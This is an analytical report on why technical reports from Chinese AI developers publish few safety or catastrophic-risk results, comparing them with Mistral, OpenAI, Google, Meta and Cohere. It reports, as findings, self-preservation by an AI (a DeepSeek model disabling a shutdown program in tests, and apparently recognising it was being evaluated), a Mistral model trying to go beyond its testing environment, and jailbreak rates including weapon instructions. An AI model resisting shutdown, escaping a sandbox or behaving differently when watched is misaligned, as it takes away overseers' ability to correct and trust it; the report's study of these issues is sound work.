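# Why Chinese AI Model Reports Say Little About Catastrophic Risk: The Rival Explanations

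## What does a Chinese model report say about safety?

Chinese companies make many of the world's most downloaded AI language models. The main developers are DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou; Alibaba, which makes Qwen; Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi; Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which makes GLM; MiniMax; Tencent; and ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok. When these companies release a major model, they usually publish a technical report that describes how they built it and how well it performs.

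Most Chinese model reports give no safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety tests for only 3.6% of them, according to the Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The developers that do publish results mostly measure whether a model produces harmful or forbidden text. They seldom address catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm from cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or AI that escapes human control.

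### Reports, system cards and weights

Some developers also publish a system card, which describes a model's safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States do so for their major releases. But people use the term loosely. In *The problem with DeepSeek*, a December 2025 article in the newsletter Transformer, Shakeel Hashim found no mention of pre-release safety testing in what he called the system card for DeepSeek's V3.2 model.

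The missing tests matter more for these models than for most because of how the companies distribute the models. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that turn a question into an answer. DeepSeek's largest model of 2026 has 1.6 trillion weights. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or an API, which other programs can connect to. Or it can publish the weights, making the model "open-weight", so that anyone with enough hardware can run and adapt it.

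A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests, watch for suspicious use and ban accounts. Those filters may not accompany a copy that runs somewhere else. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains this in describing a December 2026 DeepSeek policy, under which the company plans to test models it is considering releasing for download with its service-level protections switched off. Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests, and that training is stored in the weights, but Hashim calls such guardrails trivial to remove once people have the files.

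A developer cannot take back an open-weight model's files after publishing them. Hashim gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies continued to circulate widely after the model was withdrawn. A company can patch a hosted model soon after discovering a problem, but problems in an open-weight model need to be found before publication.

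Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do, or help someone do, something that causes catastrophic harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes three methods of testing for weapons and cyberattack capabilities. Automated assessments give the model multiple-choice questions, open-ended prompts or multi-step tasks. One such assessment has 322 questions, written by PhD-level virologists, about the practical know-how of running a virology laboratory. In expert red-teaming, specialists manually try to get dangerous help from the model. Human uplift trials compare the work of people who have access to the model with that of a control group who don't. In one trial, the group with access was roughly four times more accurate. The same paper calls the field methodologically immature and says evaluators often leave their procedures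 opaque, so a published score may not be informative.

### Two meanings of a safe model

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", and Chinese officials and companies use it for two quite different aims.

One of them is content security, the regulatory aim of keeping illegal, politically sensitive or harmful material out of what a service produces. Part of this is familiar anywhere. When Huawei and Zhejiang University built a "safe" version of DeepSeek's R1 model, safe meant that it would not produce toxic speech, politically sensitive content or incitement to illegal behaviour, as Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, reported. The political part is less familiar. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, tried out the kind of question that appears in a set of sample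 tests for Chinese developers. Two examples:

- Can the chatbot recommend any exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture? DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models named none and described the government's efforts to protect the culture of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 did recommend some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.
- What does the chatbot make of Taiwan's democratisation? Zhipu's model replied that no such process exists.

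In the sample tests, both topics come under the heading of undermining national unity.

Tests for catastrophic risk ask about something else:

- Does the model's reply to a request for help with a chemical weapon leave the person more capable than general knowledge would? This is close to how *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes an existing benchmark for weapons requests.
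- If an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) receives a warning that its operator is about to shut it down, does it disable the shutdown program? Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, put DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in this position in October 2026. The model disabled the program in 39% of tests, and in 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

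A model can do well on content tests and badly on capability tests. A content test checks what the model writes, so a model that reliably declines to discuss nerve agents passes. A capability test checks for the knowledge behind the refusal, which someone who downloads the model can reach by training the refusal away. On some benchmarks of hazardous knowledge, a high score is therefore the worrying result.

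The double meaning of *anquan* has also led to disagreement about what Chinese companies have promised. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed commitments that the English version describes as being about "AI safety and security". Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, saw a close resemblance to the commitments AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. Both sets include promises to red-team for severe threats and to be open about what frontier models can and cannot do. Colville doubts that the signatories meant the same thing by "safety". Ten of the seventeen contributed to a government standard whose list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", and he thinks that standard is the better guide to their vocabulary. His evidence establishes that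 the companies knew the official meaning, but they may also have had the other one in mind. The wording of a pledge probably can't settle that, and what the companies went on to test and publish is better evidence.

### DeepSeek V4 and what its documents cover

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, sixteen months after it signed the commitments. DeepSeek estimated that the model trailed the best closed models by three to six months. CAISI, the US government centre that tests Chinese models, put the gap between the American and Chinese frontiers at about eight months. On either estimate, V4 was close enough to the frontier that it was reasonable to ask about dangerous capabilities.

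The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) runs to more than fifty pages, with chapters on architecture, computing infrastructure, pre-training and post-training, but no section on safety. DeepSeek put effort into the evaluations, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming, web search, long documents and office work. Human annotators compared V4 blind with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks from 13 industries. More than 50 of DeepSeek's engineers supplied about 200 coding problems, of which the company kept 30, and it surveyed 85 of its own developers and researchers on whether V4 was ready to be their main coding model. Neither the training chapters nor the evaluation results include a test of refusals, harmful output or dangerous capabilities. In the closing discussion of limitations, DeepSeek raises concerns about an overly complex architecture and two training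 fixes that work for reasons it doesn't fully understand.

The separate model card gives no more detail on this point. DeepSeek (2026) describes the architecture, licence, intended uses and sources of training data, and the only tests it mentions are of the data, which the company screens for personal information. According to the card, people who use V4 through the API must follow DeepSeek's terms of service, while people who download it receive it under the MIT License, a standard open-source licence with almost no conditions on use. The contractual limits on misuse, like the filters, therefore apply only to the hosted service.

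*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers another open-weight model and includes its developers' assessment of catastrophic risks. Comparing the two reports shows which passages DeepSeek could have written but didn't, and how much such passages are worth.

DeepSeek reports as an achievement that V4 answered 90.1% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that includes chemistry. It does not say whether the same knowledge would help someone make a weapon. Beam's developers conclude, from their own evaluations and one by a third party, that the model's chemical knowledge matches that of other open-weight models and stays at the level of publicly available science. The comparison with public science is the stronger part of this claim. The comparison with other open-weight models is a weak standard if nobody has examined those models properly,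 and DeepSeek, for example, published no such examination of V4.

On loss of control, Beam's developers rate the risk as "Limited" because they found no material erosion of people's ability to audit what the model has done, measure its behaviour before release, or intervene. The rating could rise to "Critical" if the model resisted correction so far that operators could no longer reliably observe, steer or stop it. The developers' audits give the model opportunities to misbehave and record whether it takes them. A clean result is reliable only if the model doesn't notice the set-up, and Fangcun's researchers cautioned that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash often appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

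DeepSeek has some of the tools for this kind of audit. To train V4 as an agent, it built a system that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated computing environments at once and logs every command and its result. Engineers can use the log to trace the origin of any change and replay a whole session. DeepSeek describes the log as a way to resume interrupted training and reproduce results. It does not report whether anyone searched the log for actions the model should not have taken.

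Ordinary benchmarks come closest to dangerous-capability evaluations in the area of cyberattack. V4 resolved 80.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs. A model that can find and repair a flaw has some of the skill needed to exploit one, but the score doesn't measure how much. CAISI tested V4 more directly, with tasks from hacking contests. Moonshot has published results from an internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the company's risk-reduction measures, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported in October 2026. Nobody has independently verified these numbers, but their publication shows that a Chinese developer can run such a test and is sometimes willing to release the result.

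### Three reasons a result can be missing

When a report contains no result for a test, perhaps nobody ran the test, the developer ran it and withheld the result, or the result appeared elsewhere. A reader with only the report can't tell which. Hashim thought DeepSeek had probably skipped safety testing for V3.2, but conceded that it might have run the tests and chosen not to share them, and that outsiders had no way to know.

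Other information sometimes suggests whether a company ran tests it didn't publish. Colville notes that before a model can legally launch in China, it must go through a government filing process and meet the regulator's content standards. DeepSeek uses V4 in its public chatbot, so it has very likely tested V4's answers for forbidden material, even though its technical report gives no such results. The filing process mainly examines content, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to chemical weapons or loss of control. For those risks, V4's documents are consistent with either unpublished tests or no tests at all.

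Results are easier to find outside the technical reports. Some come from the developers themselves. Moonshot gave its cyber score when it announced K3.1 Pro, before releasing the weights, and a count of technical reports alone may miss such a disclosure. Other results come from outsiders. For UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers examined an earlier Moonshot model in July. In 41 tasks on flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the most cyber-capable comparison models did so in 20 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The public can learn about a model from outside tests, but they don't show what the developer knew when it released the model. Fangcun, for instance,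 tested through DeepSeek's public API and received no funding, free computing or special access from the company.

A developer that tested a model privately could at least have held it back or changed it, although outsiders can't check that it did. If nobody ran a test, the developer knows as little about the danger as everyone else.

### Five explanations

Five explanations could account for the pattern:

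- Chinese regulators examine what public AI services say, so developers direct their testing at content.
- A developer that published evidence of a dangerous capability might give the United States a reason to tighten its export controls, which limit Chinese access to advanced chips.
- Customers choose models for performance and price, so a chapter on hazards wins no business and may drive some away.
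- Developers may believe that catastrophic risks are remote, or that their own models are too weak to add to them.
- Serious testing takes specialists, time and computing power, and the companies' safety teams may be too small to do it.

All five explanations can be partly true, even of the same company, but they would lead to somewhat different gaps in its reports. A company with a small team or a low estimate of the risk would mostly leave tests undone. A company worried about export controls or customers has a motive to withhold results it already has, though it might also decide that it is safer not to run the tests.

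## How rare are published safety results in China?

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, published the count behind the 3.6% figure in October 2026. Its researchers listed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine are the seven developers introduced above, plus Baidu, best known for its search engine, and StepFun, a Shanghai start-up. Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, gives the fullest account of the method. The list contains 741 models made for products and 116 research models. For each one, the researchers recorded its release date, its licence and whether people could download the weights. They then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety results.

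| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Unexplained remainder | 13 | 1.5% |

The last row is the total minus the 844 releases that SemiAnalysis counted as either having or lacking disclosures. Neither Reuters nor Arab48 explains the remaining 13. They may be releases whose documents mention safety work without giving a result that met the firm's definition. Counting all 13 as releases with disclosures would raise the share only to 5.1%.

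According to the Reuters story on the count, which The Indian Express ran, a disclosure had to be a specific result for a named model. It could concern harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or jailbreak resistance, which is how well a model's refusals hold up when users try to trick it. A general claim that a company had safety-trained or evaluated a model didn't count. DeepSeek, for example, has a public document on how it trains its models that describes safety evaluations, simulated attacks and internal risk management. Readers can't connect any of that to a particular release, so it doesn't add to the 31.

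The definition is generous in one respect, though, because a single toxicity score is enough for a release to count. The 3.6% is therefore closer to an upper limit than an estimate of the share of releases with serious evidence about catastrophic risk. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattack, biology and loss of control.

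Of the 31 results, 22 came out after the model's release, too late to keep people from downloading a dangerous open-weight model.

### Testing the percentage

Developers usually publish the same design in several sizes, often with separate versions for chat, coding or images, and SemiAnalysis counted each as a release. It also didn't extend a flagship's result to the smaller models in the same family, which is reasonable because a smaller model may refuse less reliably. But this means a company can lower its percentage by releasing more sizes. A company that tests its flagship thoroughly and releases nine untested smaller versions alongside it scores 10%. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their percentages because companies name and number their versions differently.

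Counting families instead of releases would change the result by an amount that depends on how many releases a typical family contains and how the 31 results are spread across families. The table gives the share of families with at least one published result in the two extreme cases, assuming for simplicity that all families are the same size.

| Releases per family | Number of families | Results packed into as few families as possible | Every result in a different family |
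|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 857 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 286 | 4% | 11% |
| 5 | 171 | 4% | 18% |
| 10 | 86 | 5% | 36% |

If each family has five releases, for instance, the 31 results could cover as few as seven of the 171 families or as many as 31. The true figure is probably closer to 31 (the right-hand column) if companies mostly test their flagships, and closer to seven if they test several sizes and report them together. At 31 families, published results look much less rare by family than by release, while at seven the share barely rises from the 3.6% of releases. In both cases most families have no published result. Results available at launch remain scarce, with at most 5% of families having one on the same assumption.

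A count can also group models too broadly. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 entries in China's official register of generative AI services and found that it records model families and mostly misses new versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two quite different models, share one entry. If SemiAnalysis had grouped models that way, a test of either would have counted as a test of both, and perhaps of every later DeepSeek model.

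The percentage also covers 2021 and 2022, when few companies anywhere published safety results for particular models. The practice is so recent that American states are only now writing it into law. Including those years lowers the percentage for reasons that mostly aren't specific to Chinese companies. Excluding research models makes little difference. Even if all 31 results belonged to product models, the share would be 4.2%.

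The count by itself can't rule out that half of the flagship releases, which matter most, came with a safety score of some kind. Half of a group could have a published result only if the group had at most 62 releases, and nine companies with about seven flagships each since 2021 would make a group of roughly that size. A share that high seems unlikely, given that DeepSeek published no safety score with V4, but settling it would take a count of flagships alone.

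SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, but American companies also release small models and variants with much less documentation. Counted the same way, they would probably also fall well below 100%. The 3.6% therefore shows how little Chinese companies publish, but not the size of the gap between the two countries.

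The count also doesn't measure how much testing goes on. Baptista's *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, the French version of the Reuters story, notes that the report covers public disclosure and leaves open whether companies tested internally. Some test results also reach the public in a form that the count could not include. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, released evaluations of 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine of Alibaba's Qwen models and four from Zhipu. It rated two high-risk and nine medium-risk. But CAICT anonymised most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a reader usually can't tell which model got which result.

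The count also stops in mid-September 2026, and more happened in the following weeks. The October headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* include a new safety department at ByteDance and Moonshot's curbs on its Kimi model's hacking ability.

### Grades for the flagships

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) avoids the problem of variants by looking mainly at each company's current flagship model. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. This edition covers nine companies, three of them Chinese. Their flagships were DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Alibaba Cloud's Qwen 3.5 Max.

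The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. They used public documents and a survey, which Z.ai answered and the other two Chinese companies did not. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. The indicators had no fixed weights, so the experts could decide which mattered most within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get the overall grade.

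| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Previous edition | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- |

Anthropic had the highest overall grade of the nine companies. Risk assessment, the domain closest to this report's subject, covers dangerous-capability evaluations, how hard a company tries to draw out a model's abilities, human uplift trials, outside review, outside testing before release, and bug bounties, which are rewards for people who report safety flaws. All three Chinese companies failed it, as did Mistral, the French developer, because they had published little or nothing for the reviewers to assess.

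The evidence sheets are more informative than the letter grades they support. All five American companies had published biological and chemical weapons evaluations of their flagships. The sheets include no mention of any for DeepSeek V4 or Qwen 3.5 Max. According to the GLM-5 entry, Z.ai released the same version that went through its final round of safety evaluations, but the entry gives no details of those evaluations.

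The institute again found nothing on cyberattack for DeepSeek and Alibaba. Z.ai had published one relevant score, 43.2% for GLM-5 on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The institute didn't count this as risk assessment, because Z.ai had reported the score as a measure of ability. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 uses the same benchmark in its section on cyber risk. So some of the safety evidence that seems to be missing has been published as a measure of ability, without discussion of what it implies for misuse. This could also affect SemiAnalysis's count, because someone has to decide whether such a score is a dangerous-capability result.

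For other risks, the developer reports no number. CAISI noted that Z.ai reported no results of its own on agent security for the later GLM-5.2. CAISI tests agent security by checking whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent through instructions planted in an email, a calendar event or a document.

Z.ai and Alibaba did better on current harms, each receiving a C-. That grade draws partly on safety benchmarks run by outside researchers, so a company can earn a decent grade without publishing much itself. In risk assessment, reviewers have nothing to credit if a company publishes nothing. The institute acknowledges that it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. An F in risk assessment is best read as a sign that the company published almost nothing, and its private testing could be better or just as bad.

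Between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the next edition, DeepSeek's overall grade fell from D to F, and Z.ai's from D to D-. The evidence for the earlier edition ended on 8 November 2025, before the release of V4. I would not make much of the decline, though, because the newer edition also had one new reviewer and two new indicators.

The institute is not neutral, since it wants companies to commit to pausing development unilaterally when a model reaches a danger threshold. One of its indicators records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Plans for existential risks make up a sixth of the overall grade, and all three Chinese companies failed that domain. A company that considers those risks remote will almost inevitably do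 badly there. Different beliefs about risk are one of the explanations under examination, so the grade is awkward evidence for choosing between them.

The institute took some steps to be fair to the Chinese companies. It gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese AI rules for each domain, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The risk-assessment grades also depend less on the institute's politics than the overall grades do, since anyone can check whether a company has published a test of a particular danger. But they cover only three Chinese companies, leaving out Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent and ByteDance. The American flagships in the comparison also all run on their makers' servers, while V4 and GLM-5 are open-weight, so the difference in what companies publish could come from how they release their models as well as from where they are based.

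### Two facts to explain

Most Chinese model releases come with no published safety results. The results that companies do publish mostly concern what a model will say, with little on whether it could help someone cause mass harm or might act against its operators' wishes.

The first fact is well supported, and part of it is easy to explain. Many of the 813 releases without results are probably minor variants, and a developer in any country might not bother to write a safety chapter for a small coding model. Missing results for flagship models are harder to explain.

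The evidence for the second fact is thinner, because the news accounts don't sort the 31 results by subject. It rests on SemiAnalysis's finding that no frontier text model had public tests across all three catastrophic risks, and on individual cases. One case is Huawei, which is not among the nine companies. According to Jackson, Huawei reported that its "safe" version of DeepSeek's R1, built to avoid toxic and politically sensitive speech, blocked nearly 100% of 14 common threats but only a little over 40% of jailbreak attempts.

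DeepSeek has also published a jailbreak figure. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* found in the company's technical papers that its model gave in to jailbreaks up to three times as often as comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. Jailbreak tests are close to the boundary between the two kinds of safety, since a jailbroken model may provide instructions for a weapon, as R1 did for the newsletter's own testers. But a jailbreak rate measures how often the model complies, not whether the instructions would help anyone who couldn't already find them.

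The published safety results are mostly about content, but there are exceptions. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Alibaba with being open about its models' tendency towards misalignment, which means pursuing aims or using means that developers and users did not intend. Moonshot has published its cyber score.

An explanation for why most companies publish no safety results need not explain why the published results are mostly about content. Rules that require content tests could account for what companies test, but companies that have run those tests for the regulator could publish the results, and most don't. Fear of American export controls might lead a company to withhold evidence that its model can hack, but it is a poor reason to withhold a toxicity score. If customers don't care about safety chapters, that could explain why so few exist, but not why those few are mostly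 about content. A low estimate of catastrophic risk would explain why nobody tested for bioweapons, but a company with that belief could still publish its content results. Small safety teams could produce both patterns if they have no time to write up most releases and use ready-made content benchmarks when they do write one up.

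## Do open-weight developers elsewhere publish more?

If companies outside China publish just as little about catastrophic risk when they release a model's weights, Chinese regulation and US export controls explain less of the gap. The American flagship models in the Future of Life Institute's index don't test this, because they all run on their makers' servers. A fairer test is to compare open-weight models with each other. Mistral, in Paris, is a close comparison because it releases its flagship models for download, as DeepSeek and Z.ai do. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Canadian company Cohere have also released open-weight models, and the amount they publish about risk varies a good deal.

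### Mistral

In December 2025 Mistral released Large 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and modify a model freely. When announcing it, Mistral compared Large 3 with the best open-weight models on general questions and gave its rank on a public leaderboard. The Future of Life Institute looked for tests of Large 3 on biological and chemical weapons and on cyberattack, and marked both "Not Mentioned", as it did for DeepSeek V4. It also found that Mistral had no published frontier safety policy, which would set out the catastrophic risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold.

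Mistral came last of the nine companies in the July 2026 index, with an F and a score of 0.33. DeepSeek also got an F, with 0.47. Their letter grades differ in only one of the six domains, current harms, where DeepSeek got a D- and Mistral an F. That domain depends partly on benchmarks run by outsiders, so DeepSeek's small lead is weak evidence that it discloses more.

The reviewers added that Mistral's leadership "consistently downplays — and at times dismisses — frontier risk". When American AI executives later warned, in September 2026, that AI could threaten humanity's existence, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismissed their warnings as self-serving, according to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions*. Mensch competes with those executives, so he has a commercial reason to say so whether or not he believes it. Either way, a company can neglect catastrophic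 risk in its documents without any pressure from Beijing or Washington.

Mistral and DeepSeek differ in how much else they publish, though. The *Mistral Transparency Report* by CRFM, a Stanford University centre that studies large AI models, gives Mistral's closed model Medium 3 a zero on each of its first 26 indicators, which cover training data, computing power, hardware and energy. Mistral tells customers that it doesn't communicate about its training datasets. A general reluctance to publish could explain Mistral's silence about risk, but not DeepSeek's, since DeepSeek published a long technical report on V4.

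### Large 4

Mistral changed its approach somewhat with Large 4, a model with about a trillion weights. It opened a preview through its API on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. In between, according to Cybernews, it planned to let cybersecurity experts and government authorities test a version with fewer safety restrictions. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that Mistral would release the weights once security tests were complete.

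Mistral also published a good deal about the model's hacking-related skills, mostly to advertise them. Large 4 solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from security competitions. On one test of finding and exploiting flaws from start to finish, it scored 81.7%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored zero after declining tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Mistral argues that defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real, which the safety filters in closed models can prevent. That is true, but attackers need to do the same, and Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

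Mistral's main reassurance is a refusal rate, which it measured by giving each model the cyber-related requests from three public collections of harmful prompts.

| Model | Developer's country | Harmful cyber requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 97% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | United States | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 51% |

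Mistral ran the test and its own model came first, so the exact ranking should be treated with some caution. But the company had no obvious reason to favour two Chinese models over Google's Gemma, and the large gap is between DeepSeek and all the others. Chinese models evidently don't have low refusal rates in general.

The refusal rate is also less reassuring for the downloaded model than for the hosted one. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports Mistral's warning that its API safeguards don't automatically carry over to copies that other people run, so those people need to add their own. The refusal rate also doesn't show how Large 4 would respond to an attacker who had trained the refusals away.

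Mistral has disclosed one observation that bears on loss of control. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, that this was expected, and that the company had prevented it. Cybernews reported the remark without saying how often this happened, in what kind of task, or what the model was trying to reach. The remark is almost useless as evidence, but Mistral did acknowledge the behaviour.

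Moonshot published its cyber result for Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same month. It was better than Mistral's in one respect, because it included a score for a version without Moonshot's risk-reduction measures. By late 2026, the leading French open-weight developer and at least one Chinese one were publishing comparable cyberattack results.

### What Mistral owes the European Union

As an EU company, Mistral is subject to the AI Act, which addresses catastrophic risk. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with stricter duties only for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, as *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains.

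The Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to comply. Mistral signed it in July 2025, according to Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*, an entry in a directory of European software. Two of the code's chapters cover transparency and copyright. Only the third, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), covers catastrophic risk, and it applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

Those providers must by default manage four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They must also adopt a safety framework, test each model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, and send a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them. The tests should include open-ended ones that look for abilities the evaluators didn't specify in advance.

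The public sees much less. Signatories publish a summary of the framework and of the model report where that is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Act requires the authorities to keep the model documentation they receive confidential, and the European Commission's text of the Code repeats this requirement. A European developer could therefore meet all its obligations while publishing only a summary.

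Mistral may not owe such a report. On its legal pages, it lists Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk. news.at could not find a classification for Large 4 in the company's documents. To classify a model themselves, outsiders would need to know how much computing its training used, and Mistral withheld that figure for Medium 3. If Mistral has no model with systemic risk, signing the Code did not commit it to anything on weapons or loss of control.

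The AI Act relaxes some duties for freely licensed models, but not for those with systemic risk. Mistral Large 4 may not qualify for the relaxation anyway, because companies must buy a separate licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service.

Chinese developers also give their regulator information that readers of their technical reports don't get, so in both China and Europe a developer may have run tests that its report leaves out. European providers of models with systemic risk have to assess weapons and loss of control for the AI Office, whereas Chinese filing mainly covers content. Unpublished weapons results are therefore somewhat more likely to be in a regulator's files in Brussels than in Beijing, but for Mistral this depends on whether its models are classified as having systemic risk, which it hasn't disclosed.

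The AI Act also covers models that foreign providers place on the EU market. On paper, a Chinese developer that offers a large enough model in Europe has the same duties as Mistral. European law alone can't explain a difference in what they publish, unless the AI Office enforces it more firmly against EU companies.

### Open-weight models from companies that also sell closed ones

OpenAI set the highest standard among these releases with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from August 2025. Its model card describes a test of what a well-equipped attacker might do after downloading the weights. OpenAI deliberately trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and judged that even this version stayed below the "High" capability threshold in its own safety policy.

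OpenAI also asked whether the release would give attackers something they couldn't already get. It ran biology tests on existing open-weight models, including Chinese ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and found that on most tests at least one of them came close to the retrained gpt-oss. This argument is weaker if every developer uses it, because each release could then be slightly more dangerous than the last and still look unremarkable. OpenAI, an American competitor, had also published a comparison of Chinese models' biological knowledge when DeepSeek and Alibaba published no such tests of their flagships.

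Google tested its open-weight Gemma models less thoroughly than its closed ones. Its technical report for Gemma 3, released in March 2025, describes multiple-choice tests of knowledge relevant to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with a test on chemical hazards, and concludes that the models knew little about these subjects. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's closed flagship of 2026, the Future of Life Institute lists open-ended questions for different kinds of attacker, red-teaming by experts, outside testers and preliminary results from a laboratory trial with human participants. A smaller model may need less testing, so part of this difference is justified.

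Meta also published less about an open-weight model than about a closed one, although the closed model came out a year later, which may explain some of the difference. For the open-weight Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta stated that experts had designed tests of whether the model would help people plan or carry out attacks with chemical or biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute found no description of the tests' methods or scope. The closed model, Muse Spark, came with about 35 pages on weapons and cyberattacks, in which Meta said it couldn't rule out that the model would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological threat without safeguards. Meta released a newer open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. The institute had stopped collecting evidence two months earlier, so its grades don't show whether Meta published as much about that model as it had about Muse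 Spark.

Cohere is closer to Mistral in size and sells mainly to businesses. It published a frontier safety policy in February 2025, and a month later it released the weights of Command A for non-commercial use. The safety tests in Command A's technical report cover harmful content, unnecessary refusals and bias. Without its political topics, a Chinese developer's safety chapter could look much like this.

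| Open-weight release | Published evidence on catastrophic risk | Frontier safety policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-oss, August 2025 | Tests on biology and cyberattack, including after retraining for misuse | Yes |
| Google Gemma 3, March 2025 | Short account of knowledge tests related to weapons | Yes |
| Meta Llama 4, April 2025 | Tests on weapons and cyberattack mentioned, with no method given for weapons | Yes |
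| Cohere Command A, March 2025 | None; the tests concern content and bias | Yes |
| Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | None | No |
| Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | Cyber scores, mostly as a measure of ability, and a refusal rate | None by June 2026 |
| Z.ai GLM-5, early 2026 | One cyber score, as a measure of ability | No |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | None | No |

### What the comparison controls for

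The eight releases are too few for statistical analysis, and I chose them because they are prominent. Among them, the best-documented open-weight models come from companies that also sell closed frontier models. OpenAI already had testers, thresholds and an internal review process when it decided to release gpt-oss, so applying them to one more model took relatively little extra work. Mistral and DeepSeek would have had to build most of this from scratch.

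Nationality is therefore hard to separate from company size and safety policies. OpenAI, Google and Meta are American, but they are also much larger than Mistral or Z.ai and had safety policies. Having a policy doesn't guarantee detailed reporting on catastrophic risk, since Meta gave few details for Llama 4 and Cohere published content tests for Command A. Policies are also no longer rare. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

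American law can't explain the 2025 disclosures. OpenAI, Google and Meta published the documents in the table before California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026. That law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, with the results and the role of outside evaluators, by the time they deploy a new frontier model. New York and Illinois have passed similar requirements. For releases since January 2026, California's law is one more difference between American and Chinese developers, and it will be harder to tell voluntary disclosure from compliance.

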